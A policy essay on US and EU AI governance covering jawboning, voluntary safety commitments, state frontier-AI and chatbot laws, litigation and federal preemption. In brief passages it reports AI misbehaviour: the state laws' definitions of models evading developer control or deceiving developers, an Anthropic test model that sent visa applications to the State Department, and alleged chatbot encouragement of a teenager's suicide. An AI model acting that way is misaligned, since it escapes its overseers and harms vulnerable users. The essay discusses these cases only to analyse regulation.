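Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private party to do something the government has not required, or could not require, by law. It matters most for speech, because the First Amendment stops American officials from ordering a publisher to drop a lawful opinion, but they might try to get the same result by asking. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute warned of this kind of abuse, saying that officials could use the June order against a company they disliked.

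The Supreme Court dealt with an early example in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from unsuitable books. The commission couldn't ban a book or fine anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though cooperation was formally voluntary.

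*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with much more power. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but she may not use her power over a company to punish or suppress the group's views.

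A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court considered federal officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. It held, six to three, that the two states and five users who sued lacked standing (the right to bring the case), so it didn't decide whether the officials had gone too far. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts, and the plaintiffs couldn't show that government pressure had caused their injuries or was likely to cause future ones.

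After *Vullo*, courts deciding whether an official persuaded or coerced a company consider the official's tone and authority over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive.

Suppose a White House official asks a developer to stop its chatbot from describing tariffs as a tax on consumers. If he only argues that the description is wrong, he is trying to persuade. If he adds that the company's export license is under review, the case looks a lot like *Vullo*. The case is hardest when the license is under review but nobody mentions it. The company may comply to be safe, and because of *Murthy*, a user who never sees the original answer would have trouble proving that the official was responsible.

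The developer could sue, but it would be suing a government that is also its customer. Courts also haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how much leverage the government has. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

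Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The dispute was still in court when Trump signed the order on frontier models in June.

This is evidence of leverage rather than a clear case of jawboning over what a chatbot says. The Pentagon is free to refuse a product whose terms it dislikes, but the supply chain label also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. The label was a response to safeguards the company had chosen for itself. A developer that saw this might find it hard to treat the same government's next request as optional.

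The government has other ways to apply pressure. Transformer reports that by July 2026 the administration had also used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI tested at least one of the blocked models beforehand, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, and says Treasury Secretary Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pushed to restore access.

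This weakens the argument as a reason to stop at security, because officials have used their power over security matters too. But widening the commitments changes the subject of the pressure. A request about election misinformation gives officials far more opportunity to influence political opinion than a request about nerve agents does.

Supporters of widening can reply that governments should ask companies to test and report rather than to change particular answers. A developer that agrees to measure how its chatbot responds to suicidal users and publish the result still decides what the chatbot says. This removes much of the danger, but measurement can also influence content. If an agency published a score for political bias, developers would probably adjust their models to improve it, and whoever designed the test would have influenced the answers without asking for any change.

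Officials may also threaten to enforce a valid law against illegal conduct. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children. The warning surely put pressure on the companies, but it differs from an official threatening an unrelated investigation because she dislikes a lawful opinion.

### Requests that change with the government

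In 2023 the White House asked companies to test their models for "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models' output.

The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Developers have tried to make image generators show a wider range of people because otherwise they tend to draw chief executives as white men. A company could therefore have adopted such a correction to reduce bias under the 2023 pledge and found two years later that the government considered the correction biased.

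The two texts conflict over what a fair answer looks like when people disagree about fairness. Elsewhere they can be compatible. For example, a developer that tests for bias by swapping the names on job applications can satisfy both. The 2025 order covers only what federal agencies buy, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. But a developer that wants federal contracts has to either meet the new standard in its main product or maintain a separate version for the government.

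Some of this disagreement has already reached CAISI. In NIST's budget request, $5 million of the $16 million increase is for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". A later administration could keep the program and define those values differently. A purely technical security tester with no wider social mission may therefore not be one of the options, since the current administration has asked for money to evaluate models on contested values.

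Even agreements about weapons can change with the government. NIST renegotiated the earlier testing agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer says people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the center still had no permanent leader, ABC News reported.

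Some of the administration's allies want the center's mission to be more stable. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asks Congress to guard the current mission "against political turnover". A law could do this, but it would protect whichever mission Congress wrote into it.

When a new government reverses policy, the amount of work a company has to redo depends on what it promised. A test for pathogen knowledge stays useful under any president. But a program to reduce bias may require new training data, new tests and new instructions for the people who rate a model's answers, and the company may have to redo all of it. It could reasonably respond by promising as little as possible.

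Child safety is a counterexample, because it has support in both parties. The attorneys general who wrote in 2025 agreed that chatbots shouldn't have sexual conversations with children, though they disagree about a great deal else. A commitment on that subject, or on how a chatbot responds to a teenager who mentions suicide, would probably survive a change of president.

The agreement is narrower than the phrase "child safety" suggests, though. If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot about gender identity or abortion, a Republican and a Democrat may each consider the other's preferred answer harmful. A commitment could avoid this problem by naming self-harm and sexual content, whereas a promise to protect children from "harmful material" would let each new administration decide what counts as harmful.

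### Who can afford to comply?

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The concern about capture doesn't depend on whether he was right about Anthropic's motives, because a company with sincere safety concerns can still benefit from a rule that burdens its competitors.

Compliance is harder for small developers. If a commitment on children's safety takes five employees, that is a tiny share of OpenAI's staff but a quarter of a 20-person startup's. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied security rules in seven American settings, including the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They warn that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms. They also think that strict terms could discourage developers from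 joining a voluntary program, and that an industry-led program would probably adopt lenient terms to attract members. A government that asks developers to commit to more may therefore get fewer signatories or weaker commitments.

Companies that join may gain more than a good reputation. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the June order's early access for "trusted partners" could give some companies the most capable models before their competitors. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues add in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that developers that stay out may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or federal cybersecurity resources. Each subject added to the commitments could make these benefits harder for a small company to obtain.

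Joint promises could also violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A developer runs fairly little antitrust risk by promising the government that it will test its own chatbot. But if several leading developers agree with each other to withhold a feature from teenagers or delay their next models, they limit what customers can buy, and a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade.

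Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. It had also held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that encouragement from officials doesn't excuse price fixing that Congress hasn't authorized. Companies could still defend a reasonable joint safety standard, but a request from the White House wouldn't make them immune.

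Ropes & Gray noted in June 2026 that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might shield qualifying exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust claims. That law was written for cybersecurity, so developers that exchanged information about teenage users or hiring would need to find protection elsewhere. But the biggest antitrust risk probably comes from a joint promise to pause development, which most people would classify as a promise about severe risks. The antitrust risk therefore depends at least as much on how strict a joint promise is as on its subject.

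The usual answer to the problem of small firms is to limit the duties to the largest developers. Mitch and colleagues call the principle proportionality, which means matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity to comply. Limiting the duties this way works well for the risks of cyberattack and loss of control, because the most capable models generally come from a few wealthy companies.

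A limit based on computing power or company size works less well for protecting children, because it would exempt a small company that builds a companion chatbot on somebody else's model and attracts many teenage users. Counting young users instead would bring that company in, but some small companies would then have to bear the cost of complying, and every company would need a way to estimate its users' ages.

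### When voluntary terms become expected practice

Lawyers who advise AI companies doubt that voluntary terms will stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray warns that widely adopted frameworks tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says that participation under the June order may become an industry norm and that the government's tests may inform later procurement rules or regulation.

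The standard of care is the caution that negligence law expects of a reasonable person or company. Courts often consider what others in the same business do, though common practice isn't decisive. Suppose the six largest developers promise to test how their chatbots respond to suicidal users. If a teenager's parents later sued a smaller company that never signed over their child's death, their lawyer would ask why it hadn't run a test that its biggest competitors considered necessary.

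Governments can also spread a practice through what they buy. Ropes & Gray cites California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state as a standard that can influence the wider market. These are predictions about AI from lawyers whose clients pay them for advice on such risks, but the mechanism is familiar from other industries.

Whether this is an objection depends on the practice. People who want wider commitments may welcome a good test becoming normal without a long fight in Congress. But companies and officials can negotiate the terms in private, and those terms can then affect competitors and customers who had no say in them. Companies that foresee this also have a reason to insist on vague wording, since a precise promise is easier to use against them in court.

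### Which harms does each argument affect?

The table gives estimates of how strongly each objection applies to five possible additions. The estimates assume that CAISI's budget stays about the same and that, for every addition except jobs, the government asks developers to do more than publish data.

| Possible addition | Takes testers from security | Influences lawful speech | Changes with the government | Burdens small companies |
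|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Strongly | Hardly | Somewhat | Hardly, if limited to frontier developers |
| Child safety and mental health | Somewhat | Somewhat; more for rules on content than for tests | Hardly for self-harm and sexual content; strongly for contested topics | Strongly, for makers of companion chatbots |
| Bias | Somewhat | Strongly for political bias; less for hiring tests | Strongly | Somewhat |
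| Election content | Somewhat | Strongly | Strongly | Somewhat |
| Data on jobs | Hardly, if a statistics agency collects it | Hardly | Somewhat | Hardly, if limited to the largest developers |

Only two of the objections apply to almost any widening, and neither rules it out. The first is that every new duty takes somebody's time, which a government can deal with by paying for more staff. The second is that every widely accepted promise can become a standard that nonsignatories have to meet. A government can deal with that by negotiating the terms in public and inviting small companies to take part.

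The objections about speech and changing politics are strongest against commitments on political bias and election content, where officials have an interest in a model's answers and a new president may want different ones. They have little force against testing whether a chatbot encourages suicide, and almost none against the electricity pledge, which doesn't concern what a model says.

Dilution is a bigger problem for loss of control than for most social harms because loss of control is the addition closest to national security. Testing whether a model breaks into systems without instructions requires many of the same engineers who test whether it can break in when asked, while a statistics agency could collect figures on jobs without them. If Congress leaves CAISI at its present size, adding loss of control to the center's testing would mean fewer tests for hacking and weapons.

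## Which of the remaining domains should be left to law?

Governments can still use law to address harms that their voluntary commitments leave out. A state legislature can regulate chatbots, a jury can make a developer pay for an injury, and a utility commission can decide who pays for a new power line. On copyright, electricity prices and biased hiring, these bodies have powers that no pledge can match. They have also begun to act on children's safety, though unevenly. In the United States, however, much of this protection comes from the states, and Congress may take some of it away.

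### The frontier safety laws of three states

The best-known state AI safety laws do little for the domains that the security agreements leave out. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the largest developers and concentrate on severe risks. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most other state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers.

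Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York adopted the same definition in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version virtually identical.

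The words "single incident" exclude most social harms. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, each death would probably count as a separate incident, and none would come near the threshold. The wording on cyberattacks is also narrow. It covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful supervision, so it may exclude those in which a gang directs the model step by step.

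The laws give some force to promises that used to be entirely voluntary. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework. If they materially change it, California and New York require them to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it must publicly explain why.

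| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit required | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois went furthest. It is the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers will have to publish redacted versions of these audits (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). New York made its law more lenient before it took effect. The original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends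 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

The reporting rules would also not cover some of the events that alarmed Washington in 2026. California and New York require developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. The Anthropic test model that sent visa applications to the State Department injured nobody, so the company would probably not have had to report it under either law.

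New York will pay for supervision without competing for federal money by charging large developers the whole cost of the office that administers the act. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois will also collect fees from large developers. CAISI has no similar fees, which is one reason a new subject would take testers away from its existing work.

### State rules on chatbots and hiring

California has a separate law, SB 243, for companion chatbots. Since January 2026, it has required operators to have a published protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user. Anyone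 injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

From July 2027, operators must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Only developers hold this kind of information, and the state is getting it without a voluntary commitment. But a count of referrals doesn't show whether the chatbot handled the rest of the conversation well, and the law doesn't require testing for that before release.

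New York has had a similar but simpler law since November 2025. Lawmakers in both states were thinking of products that people treat as friends or partners. A company could therefore argue that its general-purpose assistant is not such a product, even though a teenager can confide in it too.

On hiring, the law mostly regulates employers. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred them from using AI in ways that result in discrimination when they recruit, promote or dismiss people. It also requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. New York City has required a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools since 2023. These rules can cover decisions that a developer's pledge can't, because the employer chooses which applicants to score, what score is needed for an interview and whether a person checks the result.

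But making something law doesn't guarantee that it works. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers covered by the New York City rule and found 18 audit reports. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, or may have decided their tools fell outside the definition. Outsiders couldn't tell which, just as they can't tell whether the companies that signed the 2024 pledge on sexual images cleaned up their training data.

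### What lawsuits can do

Neither New York's nor Illinois's frontier safety law lets private citizens sue over violations. But New York lawmakers preserved people's rights under other laws, so an injured person there can still sue for negligence or a defective product.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is an example. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn users of the danger, and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had gotten around its safeguards in violation of its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

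To prove negligence, the parents have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure helped cause their son's death. Causation is often hard to prove after a suicide, which can have many causes. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, including tests and safety warnings, which a voluntary pledge rarely does.

Damages can also be far larger than the fines in the state safety laws. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had copied pirated books, while California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. A developer that takes little notice of a $1 million fine might take a billion-dollar claim more seriously.

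Courts are much less useful when nobody can identify the victim. A graduate who never gets an interview because a firm now uses AI for junior work has no contract and no injury the law recognizes, and probably doesn't know the job existed. Lawsuits also come after the harm, which makes them a poor main defense against a pandemic.

A federal law could change who can sue. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation would preserve accountability for "severe harms" without a blanket exemption. Fatima Faisal Khan, who reviewed it for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that liability normally depends on how carefully someone behaved, not only on the size of the harm. If Congress allowed claims only for severe harms, many people with smaller injuries would have no remedy.

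### The European code

The European Union has combined a voluntary code with binding law. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

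Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, they decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, describe how harm could happen, test the model and hold it back if the risk exceeds that level. This resembles the Seoul procedure, but developers must also send their frameworks and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, so an official can question a company's reasoning.

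The American security agreements have no equivalent to the category of harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. This definition fits a model that helps a political group send each voter a different false message, but not a chatbot that makes one lonely teenager dependent on it. The AI Act does, however, separately ban systems that exploit people's age in ways likely to cause significant harm.

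Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so bias could qualify. But each company decides whether a further risk is systemic. On hiring, the Act relies mainly on separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those duties.

The copyright chapter has no equivalent in any American commitment. Developers that sign it promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect training data, to avoid sites known for piracy and to respect machine-readable notices from owners who refuse to let AI companies use their work. They must also take steps against output that infringes copyright and give owners a way to complain. They don't promise to pay for training data, so a newspaper can use the code to keep its articles out of future models but not to get paid for articles already used.

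The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still binds both companies.

The legal duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to judge the code by its penalties, but the code has already affected how companies organize their work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a single framework explaining how its practices align with both the code and California's law.

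### Which harms suit law better than a pledge?

A legislature is the better choice when the people who can prevent a harm aren't AI developers, or when somebody has to settle a conflict between groups with opposing interests. Five of the domains usually left out of the security agreements at least partly meet one of these conditions.

| Domain | Why law suits it | What current law lacks |
|---|---|---|
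| Copyright | Owners and developers want opposite things | A settled American rule on which training uses are lawful |
| Electricity bills | State commissions set the rates | Firm rules in many states |
| Bias in hiring | Employers make the decisions | Good enforcement; tests of the underlying model |
| Jobs | Governments can pay for training and income support | Any remedy for openings that employers never advertise |
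| Election fakes | The culprit is often a campaign or an anonymous poster | Rules that survive free speech challenges |

The case for law is clearest for copyright and electricity. Novelists would have little reason to accept a deal on their books that the White House had made with the companies that copied them, and a developer can't set a household's electricity rate. A legislature can also pay to retrain a bookkeeper who loses her job and support her while she trains, which is more than a developer could promise. However, no existing law solves the problem of job loss.

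Law is less dependable for election content. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free speech grounds. The European duty on manipulation may hold up better than such bans because it requires developers to assess and limit a model's ability to manipulate people on a large scale rather than remove particular videos.

Children's safety should be left partly to law. A company that ignores a distressed user should face legal consequences as well as bad publicity, and California now lets people sue. But legislators would struggle to write a good technical test for conversations that last for months, and a bad one could remain in the statute for years.

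A law can also follow a pledge without replacing it. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gave websites 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The companies that signed the 2024 pledge had promised to clean their training data and test their models, but those promises hardly addressed publication.

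### Who wants Congress to regulate what?

The main proposals for a federal law agree most about severe risks. Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing under its own procedure, so compulsory testing would need an act of Congress. Several developers now want one. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for government testing of the most advanced models before release "under the rule of law", and for graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research with little human direction. The company acknowledges that its plan does not address every risk.

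OpenAI would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models too, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan thinks this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to an advisory one, and notes that the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. At Brookings, Wheeler asks in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* how to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Testing models for weapons knowledge answers only part of that question.

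The other domains are harder to assign. OpenAI wants Congress to take over the risks that the three state laws cover and leave the states free to act on other subjects, including youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education. It calls this "reverse federalism" because states try out rules first and Congress then adopts them for the whole country.

Khan objects that the plan does not cover privacy, discrimination, fraud or job losses, which would be left to whatever laws survived. She also thinks the phrase that limits what states would lose, "the same frontier safety risks", would cause years of litigation unless Congress defined it. For example, a state that required tests for manipulative chatbots might say it was protecting consumers, while a developer might argue that the tests concerned frontier safety.

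ARI's blueprint would displace less state law. A developer that met a federal duty would also satisfy a state duty covering the same conduct, but only if the federal duty protected people at least as well. States could demand more, and following the federal rules would not shield a company from lawsuits. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI, 2026), 20 organizations asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government and freedom for states to go further. They included Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which both work on children's issues. Even so, the signatories treated extra safety rules for children's chatbots as deserving Congress's attention, but not as part of the minimum they would accept.

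Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has the widest plan. She wants NIST to set standards for catastrophic risks and independent auditors to confirm that a model meets them before release, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She also wants protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of consequential decisions.

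Cantwell's October plan is still a set of principles. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that it could become more than one bill and that her staff had not decided how to enforce it. The Democrats' victory in the midterms makes her plan more important because it could return her to the committee's chair. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the states' rules with a single national standard.

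### What preemption could remove

Londono is asking for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. This can be harmless if the federal law is at least as strong, but combining broad preemption with narrow federal duties is dangerous.

Suppose Congress requires developers to test for weapons, hacking and loss of control, and in the same law forbids states from regulating AI models. A chatbot company could then argue that California's rules on suicide and self-harm were void, and a company that sells hiring software could make a similar argument about New York City's audit requirement. If the companies won, no federal duty would replace the old ones. Officials might have left these subjects out of their voluntary commitments because the states were already handling them.

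In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). LawAI, a legal research group, judged that the measure would have eliminated nearly all state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing".

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations than any other state, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) noted. The privacy group EPIC maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband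 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration can still sue a state, but a lasting nationwide ban on such laws would almost certainly have to come from Congress.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It made an exception for "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, as Global Government Forum's *US unveils AI policy framework to protect children, creators and free speech* reported. California's companion chatbot law applies only to chatbots, so a court might decide that it isn't "generally applicable" and that the exception doesn't cover it.

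The main House proposal, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft's duties for frontier developers closely follow the three state laws. Those duties would limit the loss of state protections against severe risks, but not against other risks. The draft might preempt a state rule on how to test a chatbot before release, since that could count as regulating development, but probably not a rule on reminding a 14-year-old to take a break. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

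Timing creates another gap. Khan warns that a federal bill could cancel state laws the day it takes effect, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests meant to replace them. Anthropic (2026) argued in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passes a strong law. ARI would also require the federal system to be working, not just enacted, before states lose any power.

### The trouble with fifty sets of rules

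Companies reasonably complain that each state law may bring its own definitions, forms and deadlines. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes wide industry support for preemption as a way to avoid this patchwork. Large developers can afford lawyers to handle the differences, but a startup selling hiring software in 30 states might reasonably decide to sell it in only five.

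State laws also raise the question of who gets to decide. An article in Lawfare compares state rules on AI training with California's rules on pork. When California restricted how farmers could raise pigs for meat sold there, farmers elsewhere changed their methods, though they could have kept separate herds. A developer can't realistically train one frontier model for California and another for Texas, so a California training rule also governs the models used by people who never voted for California's legislators.

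So far the frontier safety laws have conflicted very little. Their definitions of risk and their deadlines are nearly the same. All three laws give a developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and a developer that reports all other incidents within 72 hours will comply with all three. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and it can accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. California has stopped its cities and counties from adding rules on catastrophic risk.

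In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg argues that independent legislatures find solutions that a single regulator would miss. Illinois's audits are a good example, since California had passed its law without them and OpenAI now wants them in federal law. He proposes that Congress set minimum rules on national security and cross-border harms and let states go further.

This answers the complaint about extra paperwork better than the complaint about training. If one state required a model to correct for demographic imbalance and another banned the same correction as political bias, no single model could comply with both. A federal rule would be useful in that case, whichever side it favored.

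The conflict is much smaller when a state regulates how a company treats its users. A chatbot company can show a crisis line or a reminder only in the states that require one, or show it everywhere. Congress could therefore take charge of how developers train and test frontier models and leave companion chatbots, hiring decisions and electricity rates to the states. Some rules would still be hard to place. A state that required developers to train chatbots to respond better to suicidal users would be regulating both model training and the treatment of users.

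In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a broader replacement. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The talks were already in difficulty, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Preemption also has opponents on the right, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called it a "non-starter" when the House draft came out. Cantwell and Cruz both want a national standard, but Cruz wants it to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and Cantwell's October principles don't settle how many of those laws would survive.
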